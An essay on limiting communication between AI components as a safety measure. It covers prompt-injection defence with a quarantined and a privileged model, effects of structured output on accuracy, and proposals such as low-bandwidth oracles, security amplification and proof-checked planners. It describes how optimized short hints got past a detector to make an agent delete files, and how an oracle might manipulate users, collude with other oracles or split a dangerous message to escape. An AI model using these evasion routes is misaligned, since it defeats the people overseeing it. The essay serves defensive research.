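If one deviation triples at each step, another doubles and a third halves, the channel needs more than 1.58 + 1 = 2.58 bits per step. The third deviation needs no bits because it shrinks on its own. The minimum depends only on the product of the growth factors, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), so it is the same for a single deviation that grows sixfold.

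Channel noise makes the problem harder, because an undetected error triples at every step until a later message corrects it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that a noisy channel still needs a capacity of at least log₂ λ. If the channel can't deliver any message with certainty, the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size, so the machine will occasionally stray very far.

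No such formula exists for fixing a bug or answering a letter. The theorem works because a few growth factors describe everything that matters about the task. This isn't true even of nonlinear machines, because holding one near a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere have different answers. In principle, the least a sender must convey is H(A | K), the uncertainty about the right action, A, that remains given the information the receiver already has, K. But nobody can write down the probabilities needed to calculate this for bug reports and repairs. The minimum also depends on the receiver, since a model that can guess the cause of a bug from the code needs less information than one that can't.

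### Hints of 100 characters

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of widening the link between a quarantined and a privileged model. In its bug-fixing agent, only the quarantined model reads the bug report, and only the privileged model can run commands and edit the code. Both see the code, the commands so far and their output. At each step, the quarantined model writes down the command it would run next, which the software never executes. If it judges that the privileged model needs a fact from the report to choose the same command, it sends a hint of at most 100 characters. Otherwise it sends nothing. Another model checks each hint for signs of an attack and blocks suspicious ones.

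In a test using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs with planted attacks, the pair fixed 62.5% and an ordinary agent fixed 61.2%. That three-bug difference could easily be chance. A version with no hints fixed none. The integer-only handoff had reduced the success rate by about a third, though on a different set of bugs.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, twin | Attacks successful, ordinary | Attacks successful, twin |
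|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| AgentDojo, Slack tasks only | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5% | 66.7% | 92.4% | 0% |
| Customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

CaMeL, which plans before it reads, completed only 30.9% of the tasks on AgentDojo, where hints could be up to 200 characters long. Hu and colleagues had cut its retries from ten to three to save compute, and they note that it originally completed about 35%.

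The pair did much worse than the ordinary agent on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which involve a workplace chat service. The scores correspond to 14 of 21 tasks for the pair and 19 for the ordinary agent. Chat tasks often require an agent to pass on the contents of a message or a web page, and 200 characters may be too few. Gains on travel and banking tasks offset this loss in the AgentDojo average, but they don't help somebody who wants a chat assistant.

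### What the hints let through

The hints are short, but they are free text, which the privileged model reads as English. A hundred printable characters can carry 657 bits, nearly four times as much as a five-region handoff from the integer-only agent. The limit applies to each hint separately, so a long repair can carry many times 657 bits. Hu and colleagues state that the design has no formal guarantee. It assumes that, with current models, an attacker will rarely find an injection short enough to fit, innocent enough to pass the detector and persuasive enough to work.

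They tested the assumption with an attack designed for the system. An attacking model wrote short hints and revised them for up to 100 rounds, based on how the privileged model and the detector responded. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of two goals, deleting a file and writing a code into a file, and kept the 20 best hints. They then added an instruction to each bug report telling the quarantined model to copy one of these hints word for word, which it did every time.

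None of the hints worked on the privileged model in a single step. Over whole repairs, they got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 cases, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all cases) the privileged model eventually did what the attacker wanted. When Hu and colleagues ran the 11 cases five more times each, none succeeded, so the true rate may be lower. But an attacker can usually file more than one report, and at 4.7% per attempt, 15 reports give about an even chance of at least one success.

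One of the successful hints only described a file that failed to load because a certain string was missing from the end, and gave no instruction. The privileged model investigated this supposed fault, as a careful programmer would, and eventually added the string. A handoff limited to line numbers and categories couldn't have included that description, though it could have pointed the model to the wrong file.

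Hu and colleagues also tested hint limits ranging from 50 characters to no limit. Longer hints led to more repairs and more successful attacks. They conclude that the link's capacity fundamentally governs the balance between security and usefulness, but the experiment can't support a claim that strong. They measured repairs on only 20 bugs, so a single bug moves the score by 5 points, and they estimated attack success from ten runs of the attacking model. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the pair cost about twice as much per bug as the ordinary agent, because two models worked through every step.

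### Sending only what the receiver lacks

The design takes its main idea from video compression. Consecutive frames of a film are mostly alike, so an encoder predicts the next frame from the last one and sends only the difference, called the residual. The quarantined model likewise sees everything the privileged model has done and sends only what is missing.

Suppose the privileged model has to find one faulty file among 5,000. A sender with no information about its progress needs 12.3 bits to identify the file. If the privileged model has already run the tests and narrowed the search to eight files, a sender that has that list needs only 3 bits. In the notation above, K has grown, so H(A | K) has shrunk.

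The timing of the message also matters. The integer-only agent sends its handoff before the repair begins, so the quarantined model has to predict everything the repair will require. A hint can wait until the privileged model gets stuck. Much of a bug report, such as the user's guesses about the cause and a long error log, never has to cross the interface, because the privileged model can reproduce the error and read the log itself.

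This could also work with typed messages. At each step, the quarantined model could choose from a numbered list of files or functions that the trusted code had built from the privileged model's search. Hu and colleagues didn't try this. A numbered choice would probably leave out some facts that a sentence could include, and it would rule out the hint about the missing string.

### Does a strict format make a model reason worse?

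Narrowing might also make the sending model reason less well, because it has to write in a fixed format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) reported such losses in models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Scores on arithmetic and letter puzzles tended to fall as the format became stricter, but scores on some classification tasks rose, perhaps because a fixed list of answers ruled out invalid ones.

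One of the largest losses, on the letter puzzle, arose because GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer before it had worked anything out. Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that sells structured generation, found other faults, including a JSON prompt that told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with constraints than without them on all three reasoning tasks, including 78% versus 77% on arithmetic and 77% versus 73% on the letter puzzle. dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* accepted Kurt's criticisms but argued that structure can still lower scores.

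A more careful comparison, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), kept the content of the prompts the same across formats and found that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds, and a test that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

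Open models have fared worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. In 144 comparisons with free text, requiring a format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 and raised it in 4. Three closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for the format. In one case, however, constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML and its mathematics score fell by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra.

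Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the request for a format, which lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 points on average, while constrained decoding lowered them by a further 1.6. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found nearly the reverse on 200 school arithmetic problems. Asking for JSON raised the scores of two open models and lowered a third's by 3.4 points, while constrained decoding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B in mathematics, and the request alone lowered its score by about 9 points in Lee's study but raised it by 4 in Verma's. Lee and colleagues used competition problems, which are much harder than Verma's, so difficulty may explain part of the difference. A designer can't rely on either result and has to test the chosen model with the chosen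 schema.

The format can also change which answers a model gives when many would do. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more predictable answers to requests such as naming a tree when they answered in a structured format rather than in prose. The average information in an answer fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, although only six of the 44 models showed a measurable change individually. This would matter for a component meant to suggest ideas. In *Lost in Formatting* (2026), a study of extracting facts from documents, changing only the format moved some accuracy scores by more than 40%, and no format was best in every case.

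### Reasoning first and filling in the form afterwards

Most of these losses depend on whether the model has room to reason before it answers. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard mathematics problems and varied how much the JSON format required.

| Format of the answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| The answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
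| One field for reasoning, then the answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| A long form with many fields | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

A form with a single reasoning field barely lowered scores. The long form required the models to restate the problem, classify it, list every quantity and its role, describe possible pitfalls and verify each step. Haiku failed mostly because it ran out of space. In a related test it hit the limit of 2,048 tokens on 49% of the problems, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score from 52.5% back to 84.0%, compared with 88.7% for free text. The lack of space also explains why Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's main experiment but none in the tests by Lee and colleagues, which used short forms. GPT-4o mini never ran out of space and still did badly, so the form itself seems to have interfered with its reasoning.

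GPT-4o did worst when Fan asked for only the answer, presumably because it stopped reasoning. GPT-4o mini handled the same request, but fell to 10% when the software forced it to submit its answer through a tool call with no text before it. Narrow interfaces risk the same loss, because a quarantined model that may output only "yes" or "no" from the first token on cannot write out its reasoning before answering.

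The remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the format at the end. In Fan's experiments, telling weaker models to solve the problem first and fill in the form afterwards recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues used one call to answer and another to reformat, and accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and got worse in 2. Hidden reasoning before the answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a single pass, with constraints that switch on only after the model writes a trigger token.

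The evidence is thinner for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the long form, but two later runs with the form scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's service, which may be right, but such changes would also make the first result harder to rely on. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on 133 competition problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

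A narrow interface suits this remedy because only the final message has to be narrow. The quarantined model can write pages of reasoning, as long as trusted code deletes them before anything reaches the privileged model. A monitor may read them first. Including a "reasoning" field in the schema and passing it on would be a mistake, since it would let free text through to the privileged model.

A valid format doesn't make the answer right. In Verma's tests of tool calls, constrained decoding raised the share of valid calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint left its accuracy at 55.5%.

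### Wider links between language models

Some researchers want to widen the link instead, by having language models pass each other their key-value caches. This cache holds the numbers a model stores for each token it reads and then uses while writing. When two models communicate in words, the sender reduces its cache to a short text, and the receiver has to compute its own cache from that text. Passing the cache directly avoids that work, much as passing a learned vector does between the two layers of a robot's controller.

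Cache-to-Cache (Fu et al., 2025) trains a small network to translate one model's cache into a form another model can use. It reports average accuracy about 3% to 5% higher than when the models exchanged text, and responses at least twice as fast. LatentMAS (2025) connects several agents that run the same model and needs no extra training. Each agent feeds its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing out its thoughts, then passes its cache to the next agent. LatentMAS reports accuracy up to 14.6% higher than its baselines, 71% to 84% fewer output tokens, and about four times the speed.

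Both cases compare against agents that write to each other in prose, not agents that send a well-chosen typed message. Much of the speedup comes from not writing long texts, which a message such as "slot 17" also avoids. The highest figures are best cases from fairly small open models. Still, some of what a model has worked out is plausibly hard to put into words, and a designer who insists on narrow types gives that up.

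Qwen3-8B's cache stores 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each, while the token itself carries at most about 17 bits. An honest sender uses far less than the cache's full capacity because the text it has read determines the cache's contents, but a dishonest sender could use much more.

A monitor on such a link can check little beyond whether the numbers have the right count and lie within a normal range. It can't list the possible messages, reject forbidden ones or rewrite the rest in canonical form. Researchers could train another network to translate the vectors into words, but the translation might omit the very information the sender was hiding. If the system logs everything the sender read, a trusted copy of the sender could recompute the cache to check for tampering. This would detect a hijacked server but wouldn't reveal what the numbers meant.

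Passing on a cache creates a more basic problem for defence against prompt injection. A receiver that takes over the cache a quarantined model built from a hostile email has in effect read the email. The quarantine then gives no protection, even though no text has crossed the interface.

### Which tasks tolerate narrow messages

Narrowing an interface reduces capability least when the receiver has to choose among a few options that the designer can list in advance, as in booking a meeting, picking a product or routing an incident report. Strict formats even improved classification in some of the early tests.

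Narrow messages also work well when the receiver can examine the problem directly. The bug-fixing pair did well because the privileged model could read the code and run the tests, so it needed the report only for an occasional fact. A model that had to repair a machine it couldn't inspect would need much more information from the sender. Content that the receiver only passes along can be any length, because trusted code can carry it without the receiver reading it.

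Frequent feedback also helps. A controller that gets two bits per step can keep the tripling machine steady indefinitely, because each message lets it correct for what the last one left uncertain. An agent that can ask a second question when the first answer isn't enough has the same advantage, but each question uses up some of the total the designer allows.

Narrowing an interface reduces capability most on tasks where nobody can say beforehand which details will matter and the receiver has to understand those details to act. Replying to a complaint depends on its tone, and negotiating a contract may depend on a single odd phrase. A schema for such work either omits these details or adds a free-text field to hold them. Better models may somewhat reduce this loss, since a better sender picks more useful facts and a better receiver infers more from them. But such a receiver can also infer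 more from a short hostile message.

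## Proposals to build advanced AI from separated parts

Several researchers have proposed restricting communication to control AI that is much more capable than the people who check its messages. Nobody has fully built any of these designs. The researchers worry more about the AI itself than about hostile emails, because the AI may have its own aims and be clever enough to pursue them through what it tells people.

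### An oracle with a short list of answers

An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward for escaping, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can give any answer will choose that one.

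The proposed low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list. People write the list in advance and leave out anything that might lead to an escape, so they have checked every possible message before the oracle sends one. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The design is meant to stop the oracle from manipulating its users.

The oracle also needs a reason to answer well. Suppose L names 32 companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. The reward for naming company o can be

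R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the company's actual rank at the end of the week. Naming the best company earns 1, the fourth best about 0.9, and the worst 0. The designers must reward each answer separately. An oracle that maximised its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across several harmless answers.

Two oracles can together produce a dangerous message even if each is limited to messages short enough to trust. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, because the designers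 have vetted the 32 possible values of each half but not the 1,024 combinations.

A vetted list also doesn't stop an oracle from causing the outcome it predicts. If investors rush to buy whatever shares an oracle names, it may earn a high reward by naming almost any company. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Limiting an answer's length doesn't make it harmless if a single bit can do damage, as in Schroeder de Witt's confinement problem.

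Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. On rare occasions, chosen at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. This works only for questions whose answers a machine can score later, such as what a share price will be.

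### Questions too small to hide an attack

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposes limiting what each worker in a large group can read. He imagines many copies of himself cooperating on a task. If one copy occasionally goes wrong by chance, the others can compensate. He defines an attack as a series of messages that reliably makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding workers doesn't help against an attack, because ten copies that read the same argument will all become saboteurs.

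Security amplification means combining workers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members:

1. Define the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person asked to make up random questions would produce Q.
2. Find a level of complexity below which questions are too simple to contain an attack.
3. Split every question above that level into simpler ones, and repeat until all the pieces are below it.
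4. Have workers answer the pieces and combine the answers, without any worker reading the whole.
5. Treat the group as one worker and build a larger group out of such groups. The simplest attack on the larger group should be more complex still.

The messages that pass between workers are questions and answers, and testers search them for attacks beforehand. Limiting the complexity of messages also limits how many there can be. Because probabilities add up to one, at most 100 million questions can each have a probability of at least one in 100 million. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but doesn't know at what number in between attacks would appear.

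Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives rough equivalents for these limits:

| What a worker may read | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A picture in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

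At the lower limit, people could record the right response to every possible input and replace the worker with a lookup table. At 30 seconds per entry, this would take about 400 person-years of work, which a large organisation could manage. Reviewers could then inspect everything the worker would ever do.

Christiano proposes having people search for attacks, which would take fewer questions than random sampling. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds produce about two million a year. He expects them to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a year's work could well be worth 100 million random questions. Even 100 million random questions would have a 37% chance of missing an attack with a probability of exactly one in 100 million.

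Workers who can each read only ten words can still handle a long document by passing references to it. One worker might receive "the sentence made of the words [x]" and ask other workers about [x], much as the privileged model in Willison's design handles $VAR1 without reading its contents. If a paragraph would corrupt anyone who read it, no single worker sees all of it.

The scheme depends on pieces being simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano gives the example "when did [a] happen?", which can arise from asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. He assumes that half of all random questions come from taking another random question and picking one of its N sub-questions. If a sub-question Q′ can arise from the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

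μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Suppose N is 16 and 4,000 equally likely questions lead to Q′. Then Q′ is at least 4,000/32 = 125 times as likely as any one of them, or about 7 bits simpler. If only 20 questions lead to Q′, the formula doesn't guarantee that Q′ is simpler. A piece therefore has to leave out much of the original question. Christiano doubts that this is the right measure of complexity. He later concluded that working through references can't succeed on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

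Some abilities disappear when people divide a task this finely. A translator uses knowledge that comes to mind only when reading the whole sentence, and can't turn all of it into small questions. Christiano accepts this loss and expects that after enough rounds the group might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He cares more about whether such a group could still become arbitrarily capable by adding members, or would get stuck.

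Christiano is more hopeful about pictures. In a game that Saunders reports, two debaters argue over what an image shows. One claims that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends that with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, though three rounds are very little evidence.

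### Programming in ten-minute shifts

The research organisation Ought tested whether people can divide hard problems into pieces. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes two web apps for this. Mosaic required participants to divide a problem into nested questions, while Relay let them choose how to divide it.

In the relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. They started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, although some problems got far more time than others.

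The longest chain had 41 people and failed because of a mistake in one line of code, which nobody found in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same participant made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Security amplification requires jobs of that kind, but somebody had to understand the problem well enough to define the job.

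Ought's experiment provides limited evidence about narrow interfaces. It restricted the players' time but not the length of their messages, so the results can't show how much people could achieve by exchanging ten words at a time. Most players were also new to the method, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The time limit that defeated many players would hardly affect a language model, which can read ten pages in seconds. The hidden one-line mistake is more worrying, because a worker who sees only a small piece may be unable to notice such an error.

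### Services and open agencies

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, divides AI by task and allows much larger messages between the parts. He argues that AI development is leading towards a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent, including developing new services. Agents would be one product among many, and no single agent would need to run the whole system. Services exchange requests and results across boundaries where designers can restrict the information and resources each service receives. Services can also check one another.

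In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler applies the idea to large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Several generative models propose plans, other models criticise them, and people choose one with the critics' help. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines, while independent systems monitor the results. The design is meant to prevent a single powerful agent from making secret plans and acting on them. The main message passed between the parts is the plan, which can be as long as the project requires.

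### A planner that has to pass a proof

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple (writing as davidad), separates planning from modelling the world and recording what people want, and separates all of these from acting. The planner receives a formal model of the world and a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, and returns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A model-checking program must establish with high confidence that the policy stays within the specification, and representatives of the people affected review it before anyone uses it. AI can speed up the model checker but can't change its result. This process is meant to catch a policy that performs well in training but behaves badly afterwards.

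Because nobody knows the world exactly, the model is a set of probability distributions, and the policy has to be acceptable under all of them. Suppose engineers know only that a dam's gate has between a 0.1% and 2% chance of jamming, that a jam would flood a town, and that the specification allows at most a 1% chance of flooding. A policy that relies on the gate fails the check because the chance of a jam could be as high as 2%, although it would have passed if the model had used only a best estimate of 0.5%.

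The proposal requires people to build a model that is accurate enough for the purpose and that they still understand, and to state properties that rule out the worst outcomes. Dalrymple expects that if either proves impossible, people will find out before deployment and the plan will fail harmlessly. That seems optimistic when the model is incomplete, because a planner searching for any policy that passes the check may well find one that passes only because the model omits some real effect.

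The proposal led to Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In November 2025, ARIA reported in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this, because general models would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that £18 million has moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

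The programme, due to end in 2027, now prioritises cybersecurity applications. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites. This is a much smaller goal than bounding what a very capable AI does to the world, but projects like the CASE drone have already had success in this area.

The design has also moved away from small messages. AI agents may submit a program with a proof of any length, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to read the proof. According to Ammann, people then need to audit the specifications and the assumptions behind them, because everything else depends on them.

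### Readable to a machine, readable to a person

In the open agency model, people have to be able to understand the plans they choose from. Drexler argues that the components that carry out a plan must be able to read it, and that people may be able to read it too, "with caveats". He adds that plans are not a network's internal activations, and that people can reject any plan that is poorly explained.

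A person may not be able to read a plan that a machine can. The learned vectors in Figure's robots and the caches that language models can share are both internal activations, so the designer must forbid that form to keep plans out of it. Formal languages rule out private codes but are hard for people to read. Dalrymple concedes that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Long plans are a problem in any language, since at ten seconds a step, one person would need more than a year of working time to read a plan with a million steps.

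One possible test is to have models from several developers carry out the same plan in simulation. If only one of them can follow it, the plan probably depends on a private code. But even if they can all follow it, the plan might still be in a code that only models can read.

The essay series Structure and Guarantees (2026) argues that the inside of a system can be unreadable as long as proofs cover it. Its main example is a fully automated factory with a formally specified outer interface, where people place orders and collect goods. Inside, the machines don't need natural language, may not need cameras because they move along marked paths, and can run software in languages that no person understands. This separation keeps the world's complications away from the AI, so engineers can rely less on learned guesswork and more on methods they can prove correct. The usual purpose of boxing an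 AI, by contrast, is to protect the world from it.

The model for narrow interfaces between AI components is digital electronics. The voltage in a wire can take any value in a range, but engineers push it towards two extremes so that everyone else can treat it as a zero or a one. Layers of abstraction like this can also reduce how much people have to check. For example, if several factories contribute to one product, its specification may be simpler than those of its parts.

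The outer specification remains difficult to write because it has to describe the physical world adequately and cover requirements that no customer would think to state, such as walls that don't leak toxic fumes. The approach also suits only work that people can leave entirely to machines, which excludes most of the tasks where narrow messages cause the greatest losses.

### One part with most of the intelligence

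In 2022 Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an imaginary dialogue with Drexler in which he argued that splitting AI into services evades the alignment problem. He expects that either no service will be intelligent enough to matter, or one will contain so much general intelligence that it raises the whole alignment problem by itself. Soares warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler.

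Drexler states that dividing labour between components doesn't require limiting their competence, so an arbitrarily capable model could fill any role. Safety would come from independent critics and from the planner's inability to act on its own plans. Drexler also argues that collusion between very capable systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Schroeder de Witt's argument that capable agents can coordinate without prior agreement makes this less certain, especially if the planner and its critics are copies of one model.

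Dalrymple accepted that his planner would contain most of the intelligence, and relied on the formal check to constrain it. He agreed that the architecture sidesteps the problem of building an AI that people could trust forever, and regarded it as a stopgap. Critics suspected that building the world model might take a dangerous amount of intelligence. He replied that this work would mostly involve organising existing science, and that the planner would require the new engineering.

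The strength of Soares's objection depends on the checker. A brilliant planner may be tolerable if it can only submit policies to a sound proof checker with a good specification. If tired people or weaker models judge its plans, it can try to persuade them, and separating the parts provides much less protection.

### Harmless steps, harmful result

Christiano raises a problem with his own scheme. If one worker answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?", the combined system pursues its own estimate of the user's values, perhaps against the user's instructions. Checking each question separately would not catch this, because both seem harmless.

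A group of workers who each follow simple rules may be able to carry out almost any computation, including a harmful one. A close parallel in computer security is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together short, legitimate pieces of a program's own code in an order that gives the attacker control.

Christiano thinks that the people who divide the tasks would have to know which combinations are dangerous, and that knowing this requires theoretical progress. The oracle designers propose checking each answer before asking the next question, but this works only where an answer can be judged alone. Dalrymple's architecture handles the problem better in principle, because the proof covers the complete policy and its predicted effects. It still protects only against harms that the specification rules out, and it requires someone to predict the policy's effects.

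### Competition with integrated systems

Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubts that separated systems could compete with a single agent. He argues that less powerful services are easier to make safe but harder to combine into something as good as a single agent. He gives his own essay as an example of a task that can't be divided. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would pass that impression to another. He also expects interfaces that people can understand to be less competitive than ones that networks learn for themselves.

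In measurements so far, narrow messages have hardly affected performance on some tasks and badly reduced it on others, while learned links have done somewhat better in driving and robotics. Drexler sees no compelling advantage in a single general agent over a system of services. ARIA's decision to stop developing specialised AI counts against the idea that each task will have its own narrow model, but not against separate roles. One general model can fill all the roles, though this makes collusion easier.

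Companies will also want to remove people from the process. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's advice or on how another carries it out. The company then has little reason to keep the executive, and may connect the two systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others.

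Drexler has suggested a language for separated components that would be expressive enough to help people but too limited to be dangerous. Soares replies that somebody else's integrated system would cause a catastrophe before a system limited in this way could prevent it. Ngo summarises Drexler as arguing that AI services would make it easier for governments to coordinate and to watch for dangerous agents, if they had the political will. Ngo thinks it unwise to rely on such coordination, and ARIA's lower hopes for an international gatekeeper agreement suggest he was right to be cautious.
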